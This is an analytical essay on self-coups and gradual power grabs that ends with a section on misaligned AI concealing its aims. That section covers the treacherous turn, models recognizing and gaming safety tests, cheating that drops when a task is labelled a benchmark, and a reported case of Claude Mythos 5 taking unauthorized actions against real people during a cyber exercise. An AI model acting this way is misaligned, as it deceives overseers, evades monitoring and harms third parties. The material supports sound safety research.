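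On 4 December 2026 an appeals court also cut Yoon's sentence for sending drones into North Korea from 30 years to 23. It still found that he had approved the flights to provoke the North and create conditions for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). If North Korea had retaliated, martial law might have looked like a response to a real emergency, and legislators might have hesitated before voting it down. Fujimori could point to a real insurgency and Saied to a pandemic, but Yoon had no visible emergency, which made his motive unusually obvious.

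### What the success rates count

Two failures in four attempts is a high failure rate for self-coups. In Colpus, the dataset behind Chin and Wright's count, at most nine of the 46 attempts by elected leaders failed. Ordinary coups fail about half the time. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* (Zhu 2024) gives nearly the same rate from a second dataset, with 245 successes in 491 attempts since 1950.

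In *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, Zhu (2024) counted 83 attempts between 1945 and 2023 by leaders to stay in office beyond their original limit, of which 64 (77 percent) succeeded. Only 30 took place in democracies. Zhu calls these attempts autocoups, a word most scholars use for self-coups, but defines the term by whether leaders extend their time in office, not whether they expand their power. The count therefore includes a president who amends the constitution to allow his own re-election but excludes one who closes parliament and then leaves on schedule.

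The difference changes which cases are included. Zhu excluded 229 of the 279 cases in an earlier dataset of incumbent takeovers because the leaders gained power without trying to extend their time in office. Zhu's data include Fujimori only for the 1993 constitution, which let him run again, and not for his self-coup of April 1992. The examples also include Brazil's Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who won the right to a second term and left when it ended. Many of Zhu's cases look more like executive aggrandizement than a self-coup.

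The methods in Zhu's data range from ordinary-looking amendments to cancelled elections.

| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing re-election | 37 | 26 |
| Abolishing term limits | 10 | 10 |
| Delaying or cancelling elections | 8 | 8 |
| Declaring the leader president for life | 7 | 7 |
| Installing a figurehead | 3 | 3 |
| Refusing to accept an election defeat | 3 | 0 |
| Other methods | 15 | 10 |

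Some of the most blatant methods never failed. This seems to count against the coordination view, since a cancelled election is Fearon's best example of an event that prompts everyone to resist at the same time. Zhu argues that the leader's existing control over the army, courts and legislature determines the outcome, and that only leaders with a great deal of control dare to break the rules so openly. Two of the leaders who postponed elections, François Tombalbaye in Chad and José Eduardo dos Santos in Angola, faced opponents who had few means of resistance left.

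Leaders who refused to accept defeat succeeded least often, though the numbers are very small and inconsistent (one success in four attempts in Zhu's text, none in three in the table). A president can usually wait to close parliament until he is popular and his generals are loyal, but one who has just lost an election has to act within weeks or leave. The vote has also shown everyone how many people want him gone.

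### Why a high success rate proves little

Leaders choose when to attempt a self-coup, and whether to attempt one at all. Zhu makes the same point about ordinary coups, which took place in only about 4 percent of the years that countries could have had one. If success is worth B to the plotters, failure costs them C, and their chance of success is p, they should act only if

pB > (1 − p)C,

which means that p must be greater than C/(B + C). When B and C are equal, the plotters need better than even odds. If failure costs three times what success would gain, they need odds above 75 percent. If it costs only a third as much, 25 percent is enough.

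Zhu treats the success rate of nearly 50 percent as rough support for a threshold of 50 percent. But if plotters acted only when their odds were better than even, and judged those odds correctly, they should succeed well over half the time. Either many plotters are overconfident or some have so little to lose that they accept worse odds. Yoon may have been overconfident and also willing to accept worse odds. His former defense minister testified that Yoon linked the timing of martial law to the opposition's moves against his wife, who faced investigations, so he may have expected to be worse off if he waited.

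The success rate of self-coups can rise when resistance becomes more effective, because leaders with poor chances don't try. Suppose 200 leaders would like to close parliament, and each tries only if his chance of success is above 50 percent. Then citizens become more vigilant, and every leader's chance falls by ten percentage points.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 20 leaders with both the army and the public behind them | 95% chance | 85% chance |
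| 20 leaders with only the army behind them | 55% chance | 45% chance |
| 160 leaders with neither | 20% chance | 10% chance |
| Attempts | 40 | 20 |
| Successes | 30 | 17 |
| Success rate | 75% | 85% |

The number of successful self-coups falls by almost half, but the success rate rises because the weaker leaders stop trying. If all 200 leaders had tried at the beginning, 62 would have succeeded, or 31 percent. A dataset of attempts leaves out the 160 leaders who decided not to try.

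So the high success rate of self-coups doesn't show that their clarity is useless to opponents. An open breach might meet fierce resistance in most countries, and leaders might know this and avoid it, with some turning to executive aggrandizement instead. This also makes it hard to compare the two kinds of power grab, because leaders who choose small steps may be the ones who would have failed at a self-coup.

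### Clarity, popularity and the army

In all four countries the president announced the breach on television, but the outcomes differed.

| | President's support | Army | First major refusal | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peru 1992 | A little over half, then about 80% | Backed him | Members of Congress, who had no troops | Succeeded |
| Guatemala 1993 | Weakened, with protests under way | Went along, then withdrew after a week | Constitutional Court, the same day | Failed |
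| Tunisia 2021 | 87% backed his measures | Backed him | Speaker of parliament, turned away at the gates | Succeeded |
| South Korea 2024 | 19% | Split | Party leaders and legislators, within hours | Failed |

An obvious breach was therefore not enough to stop a self-coup. Peruvians and Tunisians had the public signal that opponents of gradual power grabs lack, but many of them learned from it that their neighbors approved. When most people support a breach, making it common knowledge helps the president, because those who object can see that they are in the minority.

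Popularity and army support went together in these cases, so we can't tell from them which mattered more. On 7 December 2022 President Pedro Castillo of Peru announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, as Fujimori had done 30 years earlier. Ministers resigned, the armed forces and police refused to support him, and Congress removed him about two hours after his speech. Castillo's approval was only around 30 percent, although Congress was even less popular. He also hadn't secured the army's support in advance, so either his low popularity or the lack of army support could explain his failure.

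Venezuela in 2017 better separates the effect of public support from that of army support. Maduro was unpopular and faced months of huge protests when his new assembly openly took over law-making, but the army stayed loyal and he won. That suggests a president can do without public support if he has the army. The opposite case, a popular president whose army refuses to help him close parliament, is hard to find, possibly because such a president wouldn't try.

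The army often decides whether a self-coup succeeds, but its choice may itself depend on the president's popularity. Soldiers in Tunis guarded parliament while crowds cheered the president, whereas soldiers in Seoul would have had to fight their way through civilians and legislators. Guatemala's generals changed sides only after the court, business leaders and the United States had turned against Serrano. Chin and Wright find that most failed self-coups fail because military and party elites defect, and that mass protests can make officers nervous enough to do so.

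The best evidence that clarity matters comes from comparing how people responded to Yoon before and after he declared martial law. According to GIGA, he had spent years using prosecutors against opponents, putting pressure on the press and sidelining the legislature. He was already unpopular, but his party mostly stood by him. Within three hours of the declaration, 18 of its legislators voted against him, and within eleven days the National Assembly impeached him. His popularity and his army had hardly changed overnight. But martial law was also far more severe than anything he had done before, so people may have reacted to its severity as well as its clarity.

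Because a self-coup is easier to recognize, failure is also more dangerous for the leader than a setback in a gradual power grab. Chávez lost his referendum on re-election in 2007, stayed in office and won another fourteen months later. Chin and Wright found only one elected leader, Joaquín Balaguer of the Dominican Republic, who stayed in power for more than a year after a failed self-coup, and he had to agree to new elections in which he could not run.

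## What changed where gradual power grabs were reversed

Leaders who gather power gradually can survive a lost referendum, but some eventually lose office, most often at an ordinary election. The political scientist Javier Corrales, who has studied these exits with Susan Stokes, says in Gultasli's interview *Prof. Corrales* that opponents can vote such leaders out even after the leaders have heavily rigged the election.

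When a leader's opponents lose for years and then win, something has usually changed. They may have learned something new about him, found a way to act together, or started to want different things from a government. Or the means of removing him may have survived all along without anyone using them well. Hungary allows an unusually direct comparison because voters faced the same prime minister in 2022 and 2026 under almost the same rules.

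### Two elections in Hungary

For the April 2022 election, six opposition parties agreed on a single national list and one candidate in each district. They ranged from the Socialists and greens to Jobbik, which began on the far right. Voters in a joint primary chose Péter Márki-Zay, a conservative provincial mayor, as the candidate for prime minister. The alliance won about 34 percent of the list vote, against 54 percent for Fidesz.

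In April 2026 Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, won 71 percent of the seats in Hungary's parliament, and he took office the following month. Few Hungarians had heard of him three years earlier (Scheppele 2026, *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*). Hern and Jacob found that opponents rarely win once a country has become an autocracy, and V-Dem had classified Hungary as one for years.

Having a single challenger may have helped the opposition win, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the opposition also had one in 2022 and lost. Hungarians elect 106 of their 199 members of parliament in districts where the leading candidate wins without a runoff, so a divided opposition loses seats it could have won together. Yet uniting in 2022 may even have lost the opposition votes, because the same six parties had won a larger combined share, about 46 percent, in 2018, when most of them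 ran separately. Some Jobbik voters apparently refused to support an alliance that included the Socialists. Fidesz encouraged such doubts with posters that paired Márki-Zay with Ferenc Gyurcsány, the former prime minister who had admitted lying to voters. Russia also invaded Ukraine less than six weeks before the 2022 vote, and Orbán claimed that the opposition would drag Hungary into the war.

Magyar didn't have to negotiate an alliance. Hungary elects its members of the European Parliament by proportional representation, so in June 2024 people could vote for Tisza without worrying about splitting the opposition. Tisza won about 30 percent, and support for the older opposition parties collapsed. Opposition voters could now see which party most of the others preferred. A year later Momentum, one of the six parties from 2022, announced that it wouldn't run in 2026.

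A scandal gave Magyar the chance to challenge Fidesz. In February 2024 Hungarians learned that President Katalin Novák, a Fidesz politician, had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up sexual abuse at a children's home. Novák resigned, and Judit Varga, who had countersigned the pardon as justice minister, left politics. Magyar, Varga's former husband, then denounced the government in an online interview that more than a million people watched. His accusations were harder to dismiss than a rival party's because he had belonged to Fidesz's circle, although he too was soon seeking office.

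Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?*, cites corruption as a primary reason Fidesz lost so much support, and revelations were multiplying in the year before the vote. But journalists had written about the wealth of Orbán's friends for a decade, and the pardon had nothing to do with the courts or the constitution. Voters seem to have learned more about how Fidesz behaved in office than about whether Orbán wanted to entrench himself. That fits the acceptance view better than the hidden-aim view, since people who had put up with his hold on power now had fewer reasons to keep doing so.

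Voters also had economic reasons to leave Fidesz. Before the 2022 election, the government refunded income tax to parents and paid pensioners an extra month's pension. Inflation then climbed above 25 percent in early 2023, the highest rate in the European Union, and growth was weak for the next two years. Yet Fidesz led the polls comfortably at the end of 2023, and the old opposition had gained little. Hardship may have weakened voters' attachment to Fidesz, but many switched only when a challenger they could accept appeared, as Svolik's theory predicts.

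The electoral rules explain the size of Magyar's victory better than the victory itself. Orbán designed them for a country in which Fidesz was the largest party and faced several smaller ones. They reward a big district win twice, because a party whose candidate wins by 25,000 votes to 15,000 gets the seat and also adds 9,999 surplus votes to its national list. Any party can benefit from this, so the rules helped Tisza once it overtook Fidesz. Scheppele describes Magyar as having won by "reverse-engineering the Orbán electoral playbook". Proportional rules would have protected Orbán from such a heavy defeat but denied him the majorities he needed to rewrite the constitution.

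These explanations overlap, and we can't tell from one election how much each contributed. Magyar's campaign also combined them. According to Scheppele, he promised to root out corruption, repair public services, regain European funds and hold to account those who had wrecked Hungarian democracy. Someone who cared only about hospitals, or only about judges, could support him.

### The new majority and the old methods

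Tisza can now amend the constitution without any other party's votes, as Fidesz could in 2010. Carothers points out that Tisza also governs alone, whereas many opposition alliances that win power have to bargain among themselves. In its first four months, the government closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had created to intimidate nongovernmental organizations. It also set up an agency to recover stolen public assets and decided to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which investigates corruption. Carothers judges the start favorably overall but expects recovering the assets to be slow, partly because Fidesz had made much of its corruption legal.

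Some critics dismiss the government's stream of online messages as "Facebook governance". Magyar also faces the more serious charge of dismantling Orbán's system with Orbán's methods. Hanson (2026), in *Can Peter Magyar Undo Orbanism Without Repeating It?*, reports that many Hungarians broadly support Magyar's drive to undo what Orbán did in office, but that analysts warn of a backlash.

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes a dilemma that any new government in this position faces. If it follows due process, the old leader's appointees can obstruct it for years. If it breaks the rules to remove them quickly, it weakens respect for the law and makes the next power grab easier. Magyar can avoid breaking the law because his two-thirds majority lets him change it. But Orbán could also say that most of what he did after 2010 was legal because he had changed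 the law, and he had public support too.

It helps to consider what a future Fidesz government could do with each reform. Closing an office that harassed critics takes that tool away from every later government. But a later government could use an agency with broad powers to investigate the misuse of public assets to target its political opponents, even if the agency was created for good reasons.

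### Poland and Brazil

In Poland the Law and Justice party (PiS) won power in 2015, then packed the Constitutional Tribunal and took over public broadcasting, but it never had enough votes to change the constitution. In the October 2023 election it came first again with 35 percent of the vote, but three opposition groups running on separate lists together won 248 of the 460 seats, and Donald Tusk became prime minister. Turnout was 74 percent, the highest since the end of communism.

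The packed Tribunal had helped to mobilize the opposition. In 2020 it banned nearly all abortions, and hundreds of thousands protested, many of them young. The fight over how Poland appoints its judges had seemed technical to many voters, but the abortion ruling showed them how PiS's judges could affect their lives. New information of this kind fits the hidden-aim view, although people who opposed abortion could see the ruling as a reason to keep PiS in power.

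Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, spent much of his term attacking the electoral authorities and the voting machines, but he never controlled the Supreme Court. In October 2022, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who ran with a former center-right rival, Geraldo Alckmin, as his running mate, beat Bolsonaro by less than two percentage points. The electoral court announced the result the same evening, and some of Bolsonaro's leading allies accepted it. Bolsonaro's supporters stormed government buildings in January 2023. The former heads of the army and air force later testified that they had refused to help him stay in power, and in September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup.

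More means of resistance survived in these two countries than in Hungary, partly because the incumbents had less time and smaller majorities. But the lack of a supermajority has also made the damage harder to repair. In Poland, Tusk has had too little power to undo his predecessor's work. Bianchi and colleagues report that the Tribunal and President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, obstructed his reforms of the media and the courts. Another PiS-backed candidate, Karol Nawrocki, won the presidency in June 2025. In Hungary, by contrast, Magyar may have too much power.

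### How much a united opposition helps

According to Nord and Lindberg (2025), coordinating around elections or other critical events is often key to reversing a decline. Corrales recommends a single opposition candidate for every post. But a study of successes alone can't show how often united oppositions lose.

| Election | How the opposition ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela 2015 | Joint candidates | Won the legislature, but the supreme court annulled its laws |
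| Hungary 2022 | Six parties on one list | Lost by 20 points |
| Brazil 2022 | Broad alliance behind Lula | Won by less than two points |
| Turkey 2023 | Broad alliance behind one presidential candidate | Lost in the runoff |
| Poland 2023 | Three separate lists | Won a majority together |
| Hungary 2026 | Most opposition voters behind one new party | Won 71 percent of seats |

Opposition parties gain most from uniting where splitting the vote loses them seats, as in Hungary's single-member districts. Polish parties had less need to unite because seats there are roughly proportional to votes, and separate lists let people oppose PiS without voting for Tusk's liberals. An alliance also has to agree on its purpose. Somer and McCoy (2026) argue in *Alarm or Caution?* that Turkey's opposition hurt itself in 2023 by wavering between an ordinary election campaign and an emergency defense of democracy.

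Voters face a coordination problem too, even with a secret ballot. A citizen who wants the leader gone may not bother to vote if she expects him to win anyway. Corrales told Gultasli that such leaders probably put more deliberate effort into demoralizing the opposition than into repressing it. He finds that when the opposition wins, in the vast majority of cases it brings out many people who don't usually vote.

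Opposition leaders therefore have an awkward choice about how much to complain. After Venezuela's opposition called the result of the 2004 recall vote fraudulent, it struggled to persuade its supporters to vote in local elections later that year. According to Somer and McCoy, Turkish opposition politicians admit in private how unfair elections have become but tell the public they can win. This keeps people voting, but it makes the threat sound smaller than the politicians think it is.

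Fearon's central claim is that the threat of rebellion makes a beaten incumbent leave. The opposition wins in Hungary, Poland and Brazil don't test it. Orbán and PiS left after losing, but they may have feared mass protests or may never have seriously considered staying. Venezuela in 2024 is a better test, because Maduro stayed in office after losing. His opponents had coordinated well enough to win the vote, but they couldn't get the army to enforce the result.

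### Why extreme tactics can help the incumbent

Opponents who doubt that they can win at the polls sometimes try to remove the leader early. The political scientist Laura Gamboa compared Venezuela under Chávez with Colombia under Álvaro Uribe, where opponents fought the president's plans in Congress and the courts. In 2010 Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked a referendum that would have let Uribe seek a third term. As Cleary and Öztürk explain, Gamboa classifies the opposition's goals as radical (ending a presidency before its term is over) or moderate (stopping a particular plan), and its methods as institutional (such as lawsuits) or extra-institutional (such as coups and boycotts). She argues that the combination of radical goals and extra-institutional methods does the most harm to democracy.

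Cleary and Öztürk use a simpler test, calling opposition radical if it tries to remove the leader before the next election rather than limit him. Even a lawsuit can be radical by this test, as was the 2008 case in which Turkey's Constitutional Court nearly banned the AKP. When rumors of a second case spread in 2010, the party introduced its plan to reorganize the courts. Cleary and Öztürk concede that Erdoğan might have gone after the courts anyway, but doubt that he could have won over so many liberals and European officials without the attempted ban.

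A failed attempt to remove a leader lets him present his opponents as the real enemies of democracy and gives him a pretext to purge them. After Turkey's 2016 coup attempt, Erdoğan's approval rose to 68 percent. Opposition parties had condemned the coup the night it happened, but the crackdown that followed still hurt them.

Even a successful attempt to remove a leader can backfire, as it did for Thailand's opposition. After Thaksin Shinawatra's party won 61 percent of the party-list vote in 2005, his opponents had little hope of beating him at the polls. In 2006 his family sold its telecommunications shares for about two billion dollars without paying tax. Protesters called on the king to replace him, some asked the army to step in, and opposition parties boycotted the next election to create a constitutional crisis. The army removed him that September. His allies won the first election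 after the coup, in December 2007, and the conflict continued until the army took over again in 2014.

Ecuador's opposition was more patient. When some protesters shouted "Out, Correa, out!" at a march in 2015, one of its leaders, the mayor Jaime Nebot, told them to remove him through the ballot box. The economy was weakening, and the protests made it harder for Correa to keep his support. He chose not to run in 2017, expecting to keep his influence under his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno. Moreno broke with him after winning, and Ecuador restored term limits in 2018.

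These comparisons can't settle whether moderation saves democracy. Opponents may turn radical where the leader is already more dangerous, so a bad outcome doesn't prove that their tactics caused it. Cleary and Öztürk expect opponents to become more radical after the leader's second big election victory, when another full term looks unbearable. Moderation can also fail. Bolivia's opposition mostly kept to elections, peaceful protests and the courts for nine years, and in 2016 voters refused to let Evo Morales run again, but the constitutional court allowed it. After a disputed election in 2019, violent protests broke out and he resigned under pressure from the army. Cleary and Öztürk thought a quick return to democracy unlikely, but Bolivia held a new election in October 2020 and Morales's party won it.

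Impeachment is legal, but Corrales warns that it often helps the incumbent, whose supporters see it as cheating. He thinks Donald Trump emerged stronger from both of his impeachments. He names Pedro Castillo in Peru and the recent case of Yoon Suk Yeol in South Korea as exceptions. Both had just attempted self-coups in public, which made it much harder for their defenders to call their removal a partisan trick. Corrales adds that doing nothing also does harm, because people conclude that a president can break the law without consequences.

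### Leaders who defeat themselves

A leader's own mistakes may matter more than opponents in reversing a gradual power grab. Williamson, Akor and Edgell's *Democracy in Trouble* uses V-Dem data to identify five democracies that survived executive aggrandizement and matches them with similar countries where democracy broke down.

| Democracy survived | Democracy broke down |
|---|---|
| India under Indira Gandhi, 1970s | Sri Lanka, from the 1970s |
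| Bulgaria under Boyko Borisov | India, 2000–2017 |
| Ecuador under Correa | Turkey under Erdoğan |
| South Korea under Lee Myung-bak and Park Geun-hye | Hungary under Orbán |
| Slovenia under Janez Janša | Hungary under Orbán |

The leaders in both columns used similar methods, such as harassing the media and appointing loyalists. But the leaders of all five democracies that survived also mismanaged the economy or became caught up in corruption, which journalists exposed and protesters took up. These leaders then overestimated their popularity or underestimated the institutions that could still check them. Gandhi, for instance, called an election in 1977 after almost two years of emergency rule, and lost. Where democracy broke down, leaders avoided such crises or deflected the blame, often onto minorities or migrants.

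Hungary's later history supports part of this. Writing in 2024, Williamson and colleagues observed that Orbán had largely avoided major scandals, and he lost after scandals did hit him. But it's easy to find a fallen leader's mistakes in hindsight. Turkey's inflation passed 80 percent in 2022 while Erdoğan pressed the central bank to cut interest rates, and he still won the next election. The leaders who survived also had other advantages over those they were matched with. Park had only a slim majority and Janša never had one, while Orbán could rewrite the constitution, so the same mistake would probably have hurt him less.

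A blunder gives opponents a chance only if voters hear about it and can still act. Even if it brings the leader down, the leader's supporters remain. Borisov, Janša and Gandhi all returned to office after losing it, and Williamson and colleagues warn that some leaders come back better at dismantling democracy. Orbán had lost power in 2002, eight years before he began changing the constitution.

### How often recoveries last

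Most countries where democracy begins to recover regain it, but few sustain the level they reach. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, define a democratic turnaround as a substantial decline in democracy closely followed by a recovery that the decline helps cause, for example by leading people to mobilize against the leader. The later version of their study counts 102 turnarounds, which they call U-turns, among 198 periods of decline between 1900 and 2023. According to Scheppele's summary, nearly 70 percent of the 102 ended in democracy. Of the 45 countries that were democracies at the start, 39 lost their democracy completely, and 33 of those regained it.

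That 85 percent success rate is misleading on its own. Scheppele calls the cases attempted U-turns, but the data include a country only once it has recovered substantially, so the rate leaves out reformers who tried but made little progress. Nord and Lindberg give a broader figure, finding that since 1994 democracy has returned through a U-turn in 54 percent of the cases where it had broken down.

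Bianchi and colleagues counted a recovery as enduring if the country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. About four in five recoveries before 1994 passed this test. Since then, by their count, nearly 90 percent have failed it. Only Mali and Malawi passed, and both ceased to be democracies in the sixth year. The paper's case numbers don't quite match its percentages, and five of its 21 recent cases ended too late to judge. Leaving those five out gives 14 failures in 16, or 88 percent, so the finding barely changes.

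The two sets of figures are consistent because they measure different stages. Suppose 100 democracies had started to decline after 1994. At the rates in these studies, about 82 would have broken down, and about 44 of those would have become democracies again. Only about five of the 44 would have held their new level for five years. The calculation is rough, since the studies define their cases differently, but it shows how recovery can be common even if it rarely lasts.

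A relapse on this measure can be fairly mild, since a country whose score slips from 0.70 to 0.64 fails the test but may still be a democracy. Sri Lanka counts as a success or a failure depending on the definition. Somer and McCoy classify it as the only one of 25 backsliding countries to have sustained a full recovery for more than five years. Bianchi and colleagues use it as an example of failure, because the president elected in 2015 to limit the office's powers tried unlawfully to replace his prime minister in 2018.

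The 90 percent figure is also a weak guide to the countries whose futures people most want to predict. Nord and Lindberg classify Poland and Brazil as democracies that never broke down, so neither country belongs among the relapses. Hungary did break down by V-Dem's measure, but its turnaround began sixteen years after its decline did, compared with an average of about five years in Nord and colleagues' data.

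The causes of relapse may be more useful than the rate for judging Hungary's prospects. Bianchi and colleagues blame officials left over from the old regime, new leaders who want to keep the powers they inherit, and an international climate that has become less favorable to democracy. Tisza has the votes to deal with Orbán's appointees, an advantage that Sri Lanka's reformers and Tusk's government lacked. But the temptation to keep inherited powers is greater in Hungary because no other party can force Tisza to give them up. Outside pressure may also be stronger there than in most of these countries, since the European Union can withhold money until the government restores independent courts.

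## Whether concealment sets misaligned AI apart from human power-seekers

Hungarians watched Orbán govern for sixteen years before they voted him out. Many people who worry about misaligned AI doubt that anyone would get such a long look at an AI system that was seeking power, because it could hide its bid until nobody could stop it. This concealment asymmetry has no standard statement, but it amounts to four claims:

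1. A misaligned AI could hide its aims by behaving as its developers want for as long as they can still correct it.
2. It could hide its acts, since people can't check everything that a fast system does in thousands of places at once.
3. By the time people noticed, they would no longer have the means to resist.
4. Human power-seekers can do these things only to a much smaller extent.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn," in which an AI hides its aims and cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise shut it down. People discover its aims only when it is strong enough to win and begins to pursue them. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky are the writers most closely associated with the view that a dangerous AI would give no useful warning.

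The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is more concerned with hidden acts. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the research behind the report, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. These findings concern how well people can monitor AI systems, and they would matter even if no model ever sought power.

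Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's Claude models, comes closest to saying that hidden aims are harder to stop. Anthropic considers it likely that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe caused by misalignment it already knows about, but only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment were pervasive and unknown. It also argues that severe misalignment of this kind is very unlikely in its models.

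The comparison with human power-seekers mostly stays implicit, although it is the part that the history of power grabs can test.

### How much concealment would help

Human plotters struggle to keep secrets because they need helpers. Saied's plan leaked before he carried it out, and Yoon's military appointments made South Korean legislators suspicious months ahead. An AI that needed few human helpers would reveal less. Copies of the same model might also share an aim without anyone having to recruit them.

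Concealment would also give opponents less time to respond. In Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey, clear warnings came years before the leader had entrenched himself, though opponents used much of that time badly. With a well-hidden AI, by contrast, Capoccia's line for what people know about its aims would stay flat while his line for their remaining remedies fell. The knowledge line would start to rise only when no remedies were left.

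Bostrom's account requires an AI that is patient and good at judging its own chances. Developers retrain and replace their models every few months, so a model with hidden aims might have to act early or not at all. Its abilities may also be uneven, so a system that is excellent at hacking could badly misjudge how people will respond to it. Both points make failed, visible attempts more likely than his account suggests. But people mostly catch the clumsy systems, and catching those wouldn't tell them whether a patient one existed.

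### Why exposure may not be enough

Human leaders have needed little secrecy to seize power. Orbán published his constitution, and most self-coups by elected leaders succeed even though the leader usually announces them. If people so often fail to stop power grabs they can see, making AI systems more transparent does not guarantee safety. The same obstacles could arise with AI. Companies and countries may not want to slow down alone, experts may disagree about what an incident means, and many people may find AI too useful to give up.

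Human power grabs also involve more concealment than the contrast with AI implies. Gülen's followers built their network in the Turkish police and courts discreetly, and Yoon's commanders met the defense minister in secret. On this view, AI differs from human plotters only in degree, and researchers who concentrate on catching misaligned AI are working on the easier half of the problem.

Exposure doesn't guarantee resistance, but open power grabs can't show that it hardly matters, because leaders who act openly are mostly those who expect to survive being seen. In a hypothetical group of 100 plotters, 50 have so much support that they would win even if everyone knew, so they act in public and succeed. The other 50 would lose if anyone found out, so they hide. Journalists expose 30 of them in time, and those 30 fail. Someone who studied only the open power grabs would conclude that exposure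 never stopped anyone, even though it stopped all 30 of the secret plotters who were exposed.

Nixon, who tried to hide Watergate, was in the second group, and a misaligned AI today would probably be in it too. Orbán had a majority of voters behind him in 2010, whereas an AI caught seeking power has no voters and its developer can usually switch it off. That could change if governments and companies depended on a system so heavily that they hesitated to turn it off, or if enough people distrusted its accusers, as many Thais distrusted Thaksin's.

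The chance of stopping a power grab is the chance that people notice it in time, multiplied by the chance that they stop it once they notice. The table's starting value for the second probability is 40 percent, roughly how often incumbents lost in the democracies that Hern and Jacob studied. The other numbers are invented.

| | Noticed in time | Stopped once noticed | Stopped overall |
|---|---|---|---|
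| Open power grab by a leader | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Concealed bid by an AI | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| The same bid, with better monitoring | 60% | 40% | 24% |
| The same bid, with a better response | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| The same bid, with both | 60% | 80% | 48% |

Detection is necessary here because nobody stops an AI they haven't noticed. But even perfect monitoring would stop only 40 percent of attempts without a better response. Better monitoring and better responses also make each other more valuable, so a history of weak responses is a poor reason to neglect monitoring.

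### Hidden acts and hidden aims

A power-seeker can conceal its actions, its motives, or both, and part of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing the two.

| | Open aim | Hidden aim |
|---|---|---|
| Open acts | Maduro's assembly takes over law-making (2017) | A closet autocrat reforms the courts, or an AI behaves well in tests that it recognizes |
| Hidden acts | Maduro's officials falsify an election result (2024) | An AI prepares to take power while appearing loyal |

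AI differs most from human leaders when it hides both its acts and its aim, and much less when it hides only its aim. An evaluator sees everything a model does in a test, just as Hungarians could read every clause of Orbán's new constitution. But she can't tell whether the model generally behaves well or is doing so only because it has recognized the test. Voters have the same difficulty with a candidate who may be a closet autocrat.

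Passing safety tests can be much weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model recognizes the tests. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden aim. An aligned model passes each test 99 percent of the time, and a misaligned one that can't recognize tests passes 80 percent of the time. After ten passes in a row, the chance of a hidden aim falls to 1.3 percent. But if the misaligned model recognizes 95 percent of tests and behaves like an aligned model on those, ten passes lower the chance only to 9 percent. Reaching 1.3 percent would then take about 220 passes in a row, which even an aligned model would manage only about one time in nine.

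Evaluators do have some advantages over voters. They can run the same test hundreds of times and change one sentence to see what happens, while nobody could rerun Orbán's first year with a different parliament. They can also examine some of what goes on inside a model. But a new model lacks the public record that voters can use to judge a politician, which may go back decades.

### What models do when they recognize a test

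AI systems now often consider, in the reasoning they write out before acting, whether they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96 percent of runs in a UK AISI test before its release, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A model can consider this possibility without concluding that it is being tested or behaving differently as a result.

The figure is much higher than an earlier one for a related model, Mythos Preview, but the two came from different tests and don't form a trend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that in about 29 percent of transcripts, Mythos Preview privately considered the possibility that it was being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese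 models had gone from recognizing almost no tests to nearly matching American models within a few months.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether recognizing a test changes what a model does. It used tools that read a model's internal states, and had a judge model assess whether awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge model marked 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 as showing this influence, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that the company said almost nothing about whether awareness made those choices better or worse.

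Evidence is mixed on whether AI models behave better when told they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. Someone worried about hidden aims would expect the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, but the experiment took only a couple of days, used one task for this comparison, and concerned cheating rather than power.

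Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found nearly the reverse at OpenAI. They compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Simply telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted its results in opposite directions. The two findings may still be compatible, because the line peralice added said that the benchmark measured behavior, which nearly gives away the test's purpose.

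A model can also behave worse because it thinks a situation is a test. During a cybersecurity exercise at UK AISI in the summer of 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one, it pressed a real software developer to approve malicious code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the exercise. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Mistaking real targets for part of the test therefore can't explain all of its behavior.

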